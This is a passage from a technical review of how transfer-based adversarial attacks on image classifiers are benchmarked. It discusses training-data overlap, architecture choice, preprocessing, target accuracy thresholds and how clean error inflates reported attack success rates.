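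On MNIST the difference is only 6.2 points, even though the full-data networks had six times as many images. This fits another reviewer's objection that access to data from the target's distribution is a strong requirement. The reviewer argued that having such data is almost like having the model, since an ordinary network gets about 99% of MNIST test images right. But the appendix table also shows the limits of this argument. FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, caused an error rate of just 5.4% on the MNIST targets and 10.4% on the CIFAR-10 targets. Even models trained on the same data have slightly different boundaries between classes, so an image that only just crosses the surrogate's boundary usually doesn't cross the target's.

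The full-data CIFAR-10 experiment is of little use for ranking the attacks because their scores are so close to the maximum. Momentum and input diversity both scored 99.9%, the skip gradient method 99.8% and AEG 98.5%.

### Changing the overlap while keeping the training set the same size

Richards and colleagues kept the training-set size constant by training every network on half of the original data. They varied the overlap between the surrogate's and target's data in steps of 25%, from 0%, where the two networks used different halves, to 100%, where they used the same half. They also varied how many classes the two networks had in common, with each network learning half of the dataset's classes, or five for CIFAR-10. Surrogate and target always had the same architecture, and the results are averages over five runs.

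They measured success as the drop in the target's accuracy on the shared classes, and reported how this drop correlated with each kind of overlap. A correlation of 1 would mean success rises in a straight line with overlap, and a negative correlation means it tends to fall as overlap increases. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing in MNIST's format, and Mini-ImageNet is a 100-class subset of ImageNet with smaller images.

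| Dataset | Correlation with share of training images in common | Correlation with number of classes in common |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.82 | 0.22 |

Sharing more images correlated with more successful attacks on three of the four datasets, but with less successful attacks on CIFAR-10. Richards and colleagues had expected a positive correlation on CIFAR-10 and have no explanation for the negative one. Suya and colleagues cite this study as evidence that removing the overlap can greatly weaken attacks, which is a fair summary of the results for CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet but not for CIFAR-10.

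The CIFAR-10 result warrants some caution. A correlation measures the direction and consistency of a trend, but not its size. The attack was PGD with 1,000 steps and a budget of 0.3 on every dataset. On a 0-to-1 scale, that budget is nearly ten times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, and we don't know whether the result would hold at that limit. The class correlations are also hard to interpret, because changing which classes are shared also changes the test images.

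Richards and colleagues also designed an attack for attackers who do not know the target's classes. At each step, it hides a random selection of the surrogate's class outputs and computes a change to the image, then averages the changes over many such selections. This keeps the attack from relying on one easy wrong class that the target may not have. On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, the number of classes the surrogate and target shared made almost no difference to the attack's success, which rose steadily with the proportion of images they had in common. Richards and colleagues suggest running the attack with few shared classes and no shared images to get a reliable lower estimate of an attacker's chances. However, it takes a lot of computation, and the experiments with hidden classes used about 3,700 hours of GPU time.

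### Same labels, separately collected images

In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) built pairs of datasets with the same labels, one from Bing images and one from Google images, for three two-class tasks (bicycles or motorbikes, cats or dogs, men or women). After removing duplicates and unsuitable pictures, they kept 10,000 images per dataset. They trained 72 networks, covering both sources, three architectures and four levels of class balance, and attacked each network with adversarial examples crafted on every other network for the same task.

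A mismatch in architecture reduced success far more than a mismatch in the source of the images. Attacks worked best when the architectures matched, even if the surrogate was trained on the other search engine's images, and almost failed when the architectures differed, even with the same data. An evaluator who carefully separates the datasets but uses one architecture throughout may therefore still overstate attack success. Alecci and colleagues tuned each attack to be as strong as possible while keeping a minimum visual similarity to the original, and tried values of ε up to 0.3, so these results do not reflect the usual budgets.

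Class balance also affected which attacks succeeded. When 80% of a target's training images came from one class, attackers could easily make it mistake the rarer class for the common one, but seldom the reverse. The standard MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets are balanced or nearly so, and a benchmark that keeps that balance will not reveal this weakness.

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) argues that an attacker who does not know the target's data should not alter the surrogate's data to cover more possibilities. Averaged over many possible target datasets, a surrogate trained on the ordinary data matches the targets better than one trained on altered data.

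### No shared labels

Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have ...*, found a way to make a target give a particular wrong answer, such as "snake", using surrogates that had never learned that class. They grouped 150 ImageNet classes into 30 broader ones, then used 15 for the surrogates and the other 15 for the targets.

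The attacker first sends ordinary images of the surrogates' classes to the target and records its predictions. If the target classifies most lizards as snakes, "lizard" can stand in for "snake". The attacker then alters an image so that the surrogates classify it as a lizard, and hopes that the target will classify it as a snake. These first queries break the strict NoBox rule, but an attacker might manage without them, because most of the pairings were easy to guess and hardly changed from one target architecture to another.

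Inkawhich and colleagues attacked six target architectures from two surrogates at once, with a budget of 16/255, using only images the target classified correctly before the attack. They compared a targeted momentum attack, which works on the surrogates' final outputs, with a feature attack, which makes the surrogates' internal activations resemble those of the stand-in class. Each cell in the table gives the share of images the target misclassified, then the share it assigned the intended label. The first three rows come from an easier division of the classes, in which both sides had some kind of dog, cat and vehicle, and the last two come from a harder division.

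| Intended label | Stand-in label | Momentum attack | Feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (terrier or retriever) | Spaniel | 27.6% / 13.8% | 75.4% / 69.2% |
| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 26.3% / 6.2% | 75.8% / 65.3% |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 25.2% / 1.1% | 59.9% / 2.1% |
| Large vehicle | Train | 29.5% / 8.1% | 60.8% / 44.8% |
| Clothing | Musical instrument | 27.2% / 8.5% | 43.8% / 8.2% |

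Attackers can therefore do real damage without knowing any of the target's labels, but the amount depends heavily on the method. The feature attack caused more errors than the momentum attack for every pair of labels tested, often more than twice as many. Forcing a particular answer was less dependable. With boats as a stand-in for large vehicles, a pairing that seemed promising, the feature attack got the intended answer only 2.1% of the time.

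A CIFAR-10 version of this test would probably be harder for the attacker, because the usual budget is half as large and the images are much smaller. The attacker would also have fewer natural stand-ins for the target's classes. If the surrogate were trained on CIFAR-100, "pickup truck" could replace "truck", but an attacker who had only the digits 0 to 4 would have to find out which of them a target mistakes for a 7.

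### Preprocessing that the attacker cannot see

Even an attacker with the exact training images may not know what the target does to an image before classifying it. Many ImageNet networks resize images and crop their edges. Li, Guo and colleagues measured how much these steps weaken an attack. They made adversarial examples with I-FGSM on a ResNet-50, using a budget of 8/255, and tested them on their ImageNet targets with and without each target's normal preprocessing. For a ResNet-50 target, that preprocessing resized the image to 256×256 pixels and kept the central 224×224.

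Restoring the preprocessing raised the targets' average accuracy under attack from 86.16% to 87.79%, removing about one error in eight. The gain in accuracy looks small because I-FGSM was already weak against most of these targets. Other attacks and surrogates showed a similar pattern. Since the attacker cannot copy an unknown pipeline, Li, Guo and colleagues recommend resizing images to the surrogate's normal input size without cropping them.

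CIFAR-10 networks rarely resize or crop test images, but most rescale the colour values by subtracting an average and dividing by the standard deviation, which is about 0.25. The evaluator should treat this rescaling as part of each network and apply the perturbation budget to the original image. If the code instead applies ε = 0.031 after the rescaling, the real limit is about 0.031 × 0.25 ≈ 0.008, a quarter of the intended budget, and every attack will look much weaker than it is.

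### Should attacks be compared only under equal knowledge?

Suya and colleagues argue that a comparison between attacks is fair only if all of them have the same information. Otherwise a new method can win because of what its attacker knows. They demonstrated this with attacks that may query the target. ODS-RGF, which uses four surrogate models, needed an average of 1,242 queries per image, while the older Square Attack, which uses no surrogates, needed 2,317. They then gave Square Attack the same four surrogates, first trying adversarial images made on the surrogates and querying the target only when those failed. Its average fell to 117 queries.

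The same problem can arise in attacks that make no queries. In the paper by Bose and colleagues, AEG trains a generator against one classifier and also uses a second, fixed classifier trained on the same data, while each rival attack uses a single network. One reviewer complained that there was no evidence AEG would beat simply training several models and attacking them all at once. To meet the standard Suya and colleagues propose, a benchmark would have to give every attack the same images and let each make the best use of them, including by training extra surrogates. They also recommend varying the amount of data, since an attack that needs a lot of it may lose its lead when images are scarce.

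Defenders have reason to keep generous assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, because they cannot be sure what an attacker has obtained. Training data can leak or turn out to come from a public collection. Alecci and colleagues describe an attacker with nearly perfect knowledge of the target as the worst case, and a network that withstands such an attacker should be safer against one who knows less. These assumptions are compatible with the demand for equal knowledge, because an evaluator can compare attacks fairly by giving all of them the target's full training set.

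The worst-case argument is weaker for transfer benchmarks. A defender who wants the worst case can run a white-box attack on their own network and usually doesn't need a surrogate. The CIFAR-10 results of Richards and colleagues also show that giving a transfer attacker the exact training set does not guarantee the highest transfer score. Finally, a defender cannot use a worst-case score to estimate how often an attacker with other images would succeed, which is what a NoBox benchmark is supposed to measure.

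## Which architectures should the target models have?

An attacker who has the target's training images may still not know its architecture (the kinds of layers it has and how they connect). If the surrogate and every target in a benchmark are ResNet-18s, the benchmark tests an attacker who has guessed the architecture correctly. If the targets have different architectures, the score depends on which ones the evaluator included and how many targets use each.

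### The usual target sets

Most standard targets are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, so it responds to a pattern wherever the pattern appears. In a fully connected layer, every unit has a separate weight for every input.

| Dataset | Network | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | An early design with a few convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones |
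| MNIST | A | Two convolutional layers with 5×5 filters, then a fully connected layer of 128 units |
| MNIST | B | Three convolutional layers with larger filters, and no fully connected layer before the output |
| MNIST | C | Two convolutional layers with 3×3 filters, each followed by a step that shrinks the image |
| MNIST | D | No convolution, only fully connected layers of 300 units |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | A plain stack of 3×3 convolutions |
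| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Skip connections that add a block's input to its output |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | A ResNet with many more filters in each layer |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | Each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block |
| CIFAR-10 | Inception-v3 | Filters of several sizes work side by side |

Network D adds some variety to the MNIST networks. The CIFAR-10 networks are all convolutional, and three of the five have skip connections.

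BlackboxBench, by Zheng and colleagues, has a larger set of CIFAR-10 targets, again mostly networks with skip or dense connections. Eight are ordinary models: ResNet-50, VGG-19, Inception-v3, DenseNet-BC, ResNeXt-29, Wide ResNet-28-10, PyramidNet and GDAS, a network found by automated search. The ninth is a robust Wide ResNet. ResNeXt and PyramidNet are variants of ResNet, so at least six of the nine have skip or dense connections.

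The four surrogates are also among the nine targets. Attacking a surrogate with examples made on that same model is a white-box attack, and a score of 100% on that pairing adds 11 points to a nine-target average. On ImageNet, Zheng and colleagues average over all 17 targets, including the ResNet-50 that serves as the surrogate.

### How much the score changes from target to target

Bose and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with unfamiliar target architectures shows how much the same attack's score can vary. The table gives error rates in percent for two attacks, input diversity (with momentum) and the trained generator AEG. Each row is one surrogate and each column is one group of targets.

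| Attack and surrogate | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | Wide ResNet | DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input diversity, VGG-16 | 65.1 | 64.5 | 58.8 | 64.1 | 60.9 |
| Input diversity, ResNet-18 | 77.4 | 90.2 | 74.0 | 87.1 | 85.8 |
| Input diversity, Wide ResNet | 68.3 | 88.5 | 99.9 | 91.2 | 91.5 |
| Input diversity, DenseNet-121 | 61.1 | 69.1 | 61.9 | 77.1 | 71.6 |
| AEG, VGG-16 | 97.5 | 96.1 | 85.2 | 94.1 | 89.5 |
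| AEG, ResNet-18 | 93.8 | 97.1 | 80.2 | 93.1 | 88.4 |
| AEG, Wide ResNet | 40.8 | 70.6 | 98.5 | 88.2 | 89.6 |
| AEG, DenseNet-121 | 93.7 | 97.3 | 81.8 | 96.7 | 92.7 |

Input diversity causes error rates from 58.8% to 99.9%. With each surrogate, the error rate is highest on targets of the same architecture. On average, it is 83.1% on matching targets and 73.5% on the rest.

However, attackers sometimes do better with a surrogate whose architecture differs from the target's. The VGG-16 targets misclassified 77.4% of the images made on a ResNet-18, but only 65.1% of those made on a VGG-16. For DenseNet-121 targets, a Wide ResNet surrogate beat a DenseNet-121 surrogate by 14 points. An evaluator who wants to model a well-informed attacker therefore can't assume that giving the attacker the target's architecture produces the highest score.

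The gap between the two attacks also depends on the target. With a ResNet-18 surrogate, AEG leads input diversity by 16.4 points on VGG-16 but by only 2.6 on Inception-v3, where the two confidence intervals overlap.

With a Wide ResNet surrogate, AEG falls behind, averaging 77.5% over the five groups of targets, compared with 87.9% for input diversity and 86.2% for the plain momentum attack. Bose and colleagues report that AEG improves on the best rival by 29.9% on average, but that figure covers only the other three surrogates. Their appendix lists a variant for the Wide ResNet surrogate, "AEG (New)", which averages 88.7%, just ahead of input diversity. It raises the score on VGG-16 from 40.8% to 86.2% but lowers the score on the Wide ResNet targets from 98.5% to 81.1%.

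### Matched and mixed architectures on MNIST

Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues (2021), in *Online Adversarial Attacks*, studied an attacker who sees images one at a time and may submit only a limited number, k. For comparison, they tested an attacker who picks the k images at random, which amounts to an ordinary transfer test. They ran this test with k = 1,000, once with the surrogate and target drawn at random from a mixed pool and once with two networks of the same architecture.

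| Attack | Mixed architectures | Same architecture |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 45.7% | 72.6% |
| PGD | 67.9% | 90.0% |

On MNIST, matching the architectures adds 27 points for FGSM and 22 for PGD. Both gains are larger than on CIFAR-10, perhaps because the MNIST pool includes a network with no convolutional layers.

The mixed figures are rough, with spreads of ±31 points for FGSM and ±18 for PGD, so a single pair of networks can give a result far from the average. The PGD figure also conflicts with another in the same table. An ideal attacker who submits the 1,000 images with the highest loss on the target succeeded on only 49.6%, compared with 67.9% for random images. This could hardly happen if both figures came from the same pairs of networks. If the random images happened to face easier pairs, the true gap for PGD is larger than 22 points.

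The mixed pool also contains some pairs with the same architecture. The paper mentions five architectures but describes only A to D, with five trained copies of each. If the surrogate and target were two different networks drawn uniformly at random from those twenty, about 21% of pairs shared an architecture. Assuming those pairs scored 72.6%, the FGSM rate on pairs with different architectures was about 39%.

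In general, if a share m of the pairs match, the pooled score is

$$R_{\text{pooled}}=m\,R_{\text{same}}+(1-m)\,R_{\text{different}}.$$

An evaluator can raise the pooled score by including more matched pairs. Reporting the two rates separately is better because they apply to attackers with different knowledge.

### Targets that are not convolutional networks

Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, argued that tests limited to convolutional networks overstate how well attacks transfer. They ran 12 attacks on ImageNet against 18 targets of four types:

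- Four convolutional networks: VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3.
- Seven vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and let each patch draw on information from all the others.
- Four spiking networks, whose units send separate pulses over time. These were conversions of ordinary convolutional networks.
- Three dynamic networks, which first look at a shrunken copy of the image and then, if unsure, at selected parts of the original. They too were built from convolutional networks.

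Seven of the 18 targets also served as surrogates. The test used a perturbation limit of 16/255 and 5,000 images that all seven surrogates classified correctly. Yu and colleagues measured the fooling rate, which is the share of altered images that fooled the target among those that fooled the surrogate.

The table averages their ResNet-50 results within each type, excluding the ResNet-50 itself. TI is the gradient smoothing used in TID-Attack. SGM, the skip gradient method, gives more weight to gradients that pass through skip connections. IR reduces the dependence between parts of the perturbation, and LinBP ignores some of the network's nonlinear steps when computing the gradient.

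| Attack | Convolutional | Transformer | Spiking | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 34.0% | 3.4% | 45.4% | 8.4% |
| TI | 28.8% | 4.6% | 48.1% | 26.0% |
| Input diversity | 68.4% | 9.5% | 66.5% | 23.5% |
| Momentum | 52.2% | 8.1% | 70.3% | 20.1% |
| IR | 59.3% | 9.9% | 60.2% | 16.5% |
| SGM | 70.8% | 16.3% | 68.7% | 23.6% |
| LinBP | 80.0% | 11.4% | 82.9% | 23.3% |

Attacks transfer poorly to transformers. Even SGM, the best attack against them, fooled them on only about one image in six, and fooled the largest on 4.8% of images. Transfer in the other direction is easier. Input diversity fooled the ResNet-50 on 36.7% of images made on a ViT-B/16 transformer, but fooled the ViT-B/16 on only 7.1% of images made on the ResNet-50.

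The best attack also depends on the type of target, so a researcher could make LinBP, SGM or TI look best by choosing the targets. LinBP leads on convolutional and spiking networks, but SGM beats it on all seven transformers. TI does worse than plain PGD on convolutional networks but better than every other attack on dynamic networks. IR beats momentum on convolutional networks and transformers but loses to it on spiking and dynamic networks.

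Details within an architecture also affect how often attacks succeed. For one dynamic network, enlarging the image parts it examines from 96 to 128 pixels raised the success rate of the input diversity attack from 16.9% to 35.6%. A benchmark should therefore give each target's full configuration as well as its name.

Yu and colleagues also tested SE and PNA, two attacks designed for transformer surrogates. Their results include exceptions to their conclusion that both attacks improve transfer to every target. For example, adding SE to PGD on a ViT-B/16 surrogate lowered the success rate against a Swin transformer from 14.0% to 9.6%.

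The paper's claim that earlier work overstated transfer is right if the earlier results are meant to apply to all image classifiers. The correct overall number is less clear, because the paper's average comes from seven transformers and eleven networks of convolutional origin, and a different mix would give a different average.

### Does similar architecture predict transfer?

Zheng and colleagues tested on ImageNet whether evaluators could choose a varied set of targets just by reading descriptions of their designs. They used three networks from each of four families: ResNet and ConvNeXt, which are convolutional, and ViT and Swin, which are transformers. Each of the 12 networks served as both surrogate and target, giving a 12-by-12 matrix of success rates.

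Zheng and colleagues concluded that architectural similarity does not reliably predict transfer. Attacks transferred noticeably within every family, but the results between families were less regular. Attacks from ConvNeXt transferred to ResNet better than attacks from either transformer family did, as one would expect, since ConvNeXt and ResNet are both convolutional. Transfer was also high between ConvNeXt and Swin, even though they process images in different ways.

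This is consistent with the low transfer that Yu and colleagues found, because their convolutional networks were all older designs, whereas ConvNeXt borrows many design choices from transformers. Its developers also trained it with a recipe close to Swin's, so similar training may explain part of the match. An evaluator therefore cannot predict whether two targets will react alike just from knowing which are convolutional.

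Zheng and colleagues propose a measure called adversarial divergence instead. For each network, they model the range of perturbations that fool it on a given image, as a probability distribution p(δ | x), where x is the image and δ the perturbation. They then compare the distributions of two networks using a normalised form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Before normalisation, the divergence between surrogate s and target t is

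$$D(p_s\,\|\,p_t)=\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_s}\big[\log p_s(\delta\mid x)-\log p_t(\delta\mid x)\big].$$

The divergence is low when perturbations typical for the surrogate are also typical for the target. In the 12-by-12 comparison, pairs with low divergence had high transfer rates.

The result is useful but not very surprising, because the measure is close to a transfer test, which checks whether the same perturbations work on both networks. The measure also requires information about the target's weaknesses, which a NoBox attacker doesn't have. An evaluator has the targets and could use the measure to avoid filling a benchmark with near-duplicates, but a small matrix of actual transfer rates would serve the same purpose and is easier to compute.

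### What an average over targets hides

Most benchmarks average the success rate over all targets, which can make two attacks look interchangeable when they perform differently on individual architectures. In the ImageNet results of Wang and colleagues, RAP and VMI-FGSM, two refinements of the momentum attack, average 53.6% and 52.7%. But RAP's success rate is 17 points higher against a VGG-16 and 8 points lower against a vision transformer.

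There are several other ways to combine the results. Suppose that two attacks, P and Q, each alter 100 images and face four targets. Targets 1 to 3 are similar convolutional networks and target 4 is a transformer. These numbers are invented:

- With P, 10 images fool all four targets, 80 fool only the three convolutional networks, and 10 fool none.
- With Q, 50 images fool all four targets, 40 fool exactly one (10 for each target), and 10 fool none.

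| Measure | Attack P | Attack Q |
|---|---|---|
| Success on each of targets 1 to 3 | 90% | 60% |
| Success on target 4 | 10% | 60% |
| Mean over targets | **70%** | 60% |
| Average number of targets fooled | **2.8** | 2.4 |
| Worst target | 10% | **60%** |
| Images that fool all four | 10% | **50%** |

P has the higher mean because three of the four targets are nearly the same. If the evaluator replaced one of those three with a second transformer like target 4, P's mean would drop to 50% and Q would lead. Averaging within each type of architecture first, and then across types, also puts Q ahead, with 60% against (90 + 10)/2 = 50% for P. This prevents a popular type from dominating the score, although the evaluator still has to decide what counts as a type.

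The average number of targets fooled per image is the mean success rate multiplied by the number of targets, so both measures always rank attacks in the same order. The full distribution gives more information. For example, P fools at least three targets with 90 of its images, while Q does so with only 50.

The worst-target score fits the NoBox setting well, because the attacker doesn't know which member of the class is the real target. But the score depends on a single architecture and doesn't reflect improvements on the others. One unusually resistant target can push every attack's score close to zero, which makes the attacks hard to compare.

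Requiring an image to fool every target is stricter still. The result cannot be worked out from the separate success rates. If r_t is the success rate on target t, the share of images that fool all T targets lies between two limits:

$$\max\Big(0,\;1-\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-r_t)\Big)\;\le\;R_{\text{all}}\;\le\;\min_t r_t.$$

Q has a 60% success rate on each of four targets, so these limits are 0% and 60%. The evaluator therefore needs to keep the result for each image. Adding a target can never raise this score or the worst-target score, so neither is comparable between benchmarks with different target sets.

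Yu and colleagues used three of these ideas on their 18 targets. They counted how many targets each image fooled, measured how often an image fooled all 18, and attacked a combined model that averages the outputs of the 18 networks. (The paper describes this average once as taken over probabilities and once over logits, the raw scores before they become probabilities, which could give different answers.)

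With a ResNet-50 surrogate, LinBP fooled the most targets, an average of 8.29 out of 18, compared with 7.74 for SGM. SGM did better on the combined model (21.6% vs. 13.4%) and fooled all 18 targets more often (1.22% vs. 0.52%). The highest rate of fooling all 18 in any test was 5.56%, for input diversity with a ViT-B/16 surrogate.

Two 2025 papers show simpler ways to reveal differences between targets. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* reports the standard deviation next to the mean. In the invented example, this would be about 35 points for P and zero for Q, a sign that P's mean describes none of its targets. *NAT* tests 41 ImageNet networks, whereas the studies it builds on used fewer than five, and gives separate results for convolutional networks, transformers and hybrids. With a VGG-16 surrogate and one attempt per image, its attack averaged 25.0%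 on seven transformers, compared with 18.9% for the best earlier method. Ten attempts raised this to 44.9%, but an attacker who can try ten versions on the target is no longer in the NoBox setting.

For a CIFAR-10 benchmark with only five or ten architectures, the evaluator can publish a table of results for every pair of surrogate and target, so that readers can compute whichever summary they need.

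### Can CIFAR-10 benchmarks include transformers?

Recent CIFAR-10 tests still tend to leave out transformers. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) uses four kinds of transformer on ImageNet but only convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, on the grounds that such small images don't suit transformers. BlackboxBench's nine CIFAR-10 networks are also all convolutional.

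The ImageNet results can't fill this gap, because a target that is hard to fool on one dataset may be easy to fool on another. Inception-v3 was the most resistant convolutional target in Yu and colleagues' ImageNet tests. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, input diversity fooled it on 43.5% of images, compared with 76.3% for VGG-16. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 surrogate, Bose and colleagues fooled Inception-v3 more often than VGG-16 (85.8% compared with 77.4%).

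Yu and colleagues suggest that Inception-v3 resists attacks because of how it splits up its convolutions. Resizing could also contribute on ImageNet, where Inception-v3 takes 299×299-pixel images and the other networks take 224×224. On CIFAR-10, Inception-v3 doesn't take larger images than the other networks.

Evaluators can adapt transformers to small images by using smaller patches. Many transformers use patches of 16×16 pixels, which would divide a CIFAR-10 image into only four, while patches of 4×4 pixels would give 64. However, a transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images will often be less accurate than a convolutional network and may not meet the benchmark's accuracy threshold.

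The other option is to take a transformer already trained on ImageNet, enlarge the CIFAR-10 images to 224×224 and continue training it on those. The enlargement, like the rescaling of colour values, should be part of the target model. This transformer would differ from the usual CIFAR-10 targets in earlier training, input size and architecture. To separate the effect of architecture from the other two, the evaluator could prepare a convolutional network in the same way and compare the two models.

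## How accurate must a target be, and how should its ordinary mistakes be counted?

Suppose an evaluator trains a small transformer on CIFAR-10 and it gets 80% of the test images right, while the other targets get about 94%. The evaluator needs an accuracy threshold to decide whether 80% is good enough, and a definition of attack success to decide how to count the 20% of images that the transformer gets wrong without an attack.

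### What an accuracy threshold rules out

A programming error could make a CIFAR-10 network label every image "cat". A tenth of the test images are cats, so its clean error would be 90%. If the evaluator counted every misclassified image as a success, any attack on this network would score 90%, even one that changed nothing. A network that stopped training too early causes a milder version of the same problem, and an accuracy threshold keeps both out of the benchmark.

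Measuring accuracy on unaltered images also reveals mistakes in the evaluation code. If the attack script omits the colour rescaling that a target expects, the target will do badly on unaltered images too, and the evaluator will not blame the attack for those errors. This check works only if the unaltered images go through the same code as the altered ones.

A target that passes the accuracy threshold isn't necessarily typical, because equally accurate networks can differ in how easily an attack fools them, depending on their training.

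### Accuracies in published work

Several papers list the accuracy of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks they used. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied which properties of a surrogate help an attack transfer in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020) tested a new way of training surrogates in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*. In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) measured transfer between many pairs of networks to build groups of networks that resist attacks together. *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution* (2020) covers attacks that may query the target, but its four ordinary CIFAR-10 targets are of the usual kinds.

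| Dataset | Paper | Networks | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Wu and colleagues | Fully connected networks of several depths | Over 98% |
| MNIST | Gubri and colleagues | One convolutional, two fully connected | 98.4–99.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wu and colleagues | LeNet | 76.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wu and colleagues | Three ResNets and a DenseNet | 92.4–94.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gubri and colleagues | VGG-16 and VGG-19 | 83.6–83.7% |
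| CIFAR-10 | Gubri and colleagues | Two PreResNets and a Wide ResNet | 92.1–93.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Bose and colleagues | Five architectures (group averages) | 86.9–93.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ravikumar and colleagues | ResNet-18 and two versions of VGG-11 | 87.2–93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution* | VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and PyramidNet | 90.0–95.3% |

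None of these papers appears to have fixed a minimum test accuracy in advance. Wu and colleagues came closest in their MNIST experiments, where they trained every network until it classified 100% of the training images correctly. This resulted in a test accuracy of over 98%, which they had not set as a requirement. Perfect training accuracy is a weak check, because a large network can memorise its training images and still do badly on new ones.

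Gubri and colleagues instead fixed the length of training, at 50 passes through the data on MNIST and 300 on CIFAR-10, and reported that every target exceeded 98% accuracy on MNIST and 83% on CIFAR-10. The 83% is what the weakest targets, two VGG networks, happened to reach in one experiment, so it gives an evaluator little reason to use it as a threshold. Ravikumar and colleagues trained for 400 passes on CIFAR-10 and kept the weights that did best on 5,000 images held out from the training set.

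Those two networks could probably have done better. The VGG-16 of Gubri and colleagues reached 83.7%, the VGG-16 copies of Bose and colleagues averaged 88.8%, and the very similar VGG-15 in *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution* reached 92.8%. The differences most likely come from how each team trained its networks. LeNet's 76.9%, by contrast, may have been close to the limit for such a simple network. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a low accuracy alone whether the training was poor or the architecture modest.

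### How clean error inflates a weak attack's score

Many papers report the adversarial error rate, which is the share of all attacked images that the target misclassifies. Write it as e, and let c be the target's clean error. Two more quantities describe what the attack does:

- s is the conditional success rate, the share of the images the target first got right that it now gets wrong.
- r is the share of the images the target first got wrong that it now happens to get right.

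Out of all the images, a share 1 − c started out right, and the attack spoils a fraction s of them. A share c started out wrong, and a fraction 1 − r of them stay wrong. Adding the two groups gives

$$e=(1-c)\,s+c\,(1-r).$$

Solving for s gives

$$s=\frac{e-c+cr}{1-c},\qquad\text{or}\qquad s=\frac{e-c}{1-c}\quad\text{if } r=0.$$

Bose and colleagues published both c and e, so readers can make this conversion. In their test with a ResNet-18 surrogate, the VGG-16 targets had a clean error of 11.2%. The table assumes r = 0. The results are approximate because the published figures are averages over several networks.

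| Attack | Adversarial error rate | Conditional success rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TID-Attack | 21.6% | 11.7% | 9.9 points |
| Momentum | 63.9% | 59.3% | 4.6 points |
| Skip gradient method | 68.4% | 64.4% | 4.0 points |
| Input diversity | 77.4% | 74.5% | 2.9 points |
| AEG | 93.8% | 93.0% | 0.8 points |

Just over half of TID-Attack's 21.6% consists of mistakes that the targets made anyway. Switching to conditional success cuts its score by nearly half but hardly changes AEG's. With r = 0, the difference between the two measures is

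$$e-s=c\,(1-s),$$

which is close to the full clean error when an attack does almost nothing and falls to zero when it fools the target every time. The clean error therefore makes attacks look more alike than they are. Judged by adversarial error, momentum is about three times as effective as TID-Attack (63.9% against 21.6%). Judged by conditional success, it is about five times as effective.

Counting ordinary mistakes as attack successes distorts percentage improvements most. Bose and colleagues also attacked Mądry and colleagues' public robust CIFAR-10 network, which had a clean error of 12.9%. Momentum raised the error to 17.2% and AEG raised it to 21.6%, an improvement of about a quarter. With r = 0, the conditional success rates are 4.9% and 10.0%, so AEG fooled the network about twice as often.

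The inflation can also make a defended network look weaker than an undefended one. Wang and colleagues count every misclassified image as a success. In their ImageNet results, I-FGSM succeeded on 36.5% of images against an ordinary VGG-16 and on 39.7% against a network defended by adversarial training. Plain FGSM and momentum beat I-FGSM by 18 and 21 points on the VGG-16, but scored almost the same as it on the defended network, at 40.0% and 40.6%. This is probably because the defended network misclassifies nearly 40% of these images without any attack. If its clean error were 39%, momentum's success rate on the images it classifies correctly would be only 2.6%. The rate for OPS, the best of the attacks that transform the image, would fall from 60.9% to about 36%.

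#### When the attack corrects a mistake

Setting r to zero assumes that an attack never corrects a wrong answer, but one result in the paper by Bose and colleagues contradicts this. Their robust DenseNet-121 misclassified 21.5% of unaltered images but only 20.3% of the images altered by the momentum attack. With r = 0, the formula gives an impossible success rate of −1.5%. If both figures cover the same images, the attack must have corrected mistakes on at least 1.2% of the images, so r was at least 1.2/21.5, or 5.6%.

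Such corrections are unsurprising, because an image that the target only just misclassifies lies near the boundary with the correct class, and a perturbation made for another network may push it across by chance.

An unknown r matters most for weak attacks. Because r can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, all that a reader can strictly conclude is

$$\frac{e-c}{1-c}\;\le\;s\;\le\;\min\Big(1,\frac{e}{1-c}\Big).$$

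For TID-Attack on the VGG-16 targets, that range is 11.7% to 24.3%. The true value is probably near the low end, since the attack pushes images away from the right answer. The evaluator can measure s and r directly by comparing each target's answers before and after the attack.

#### Can clean error change a ranking?

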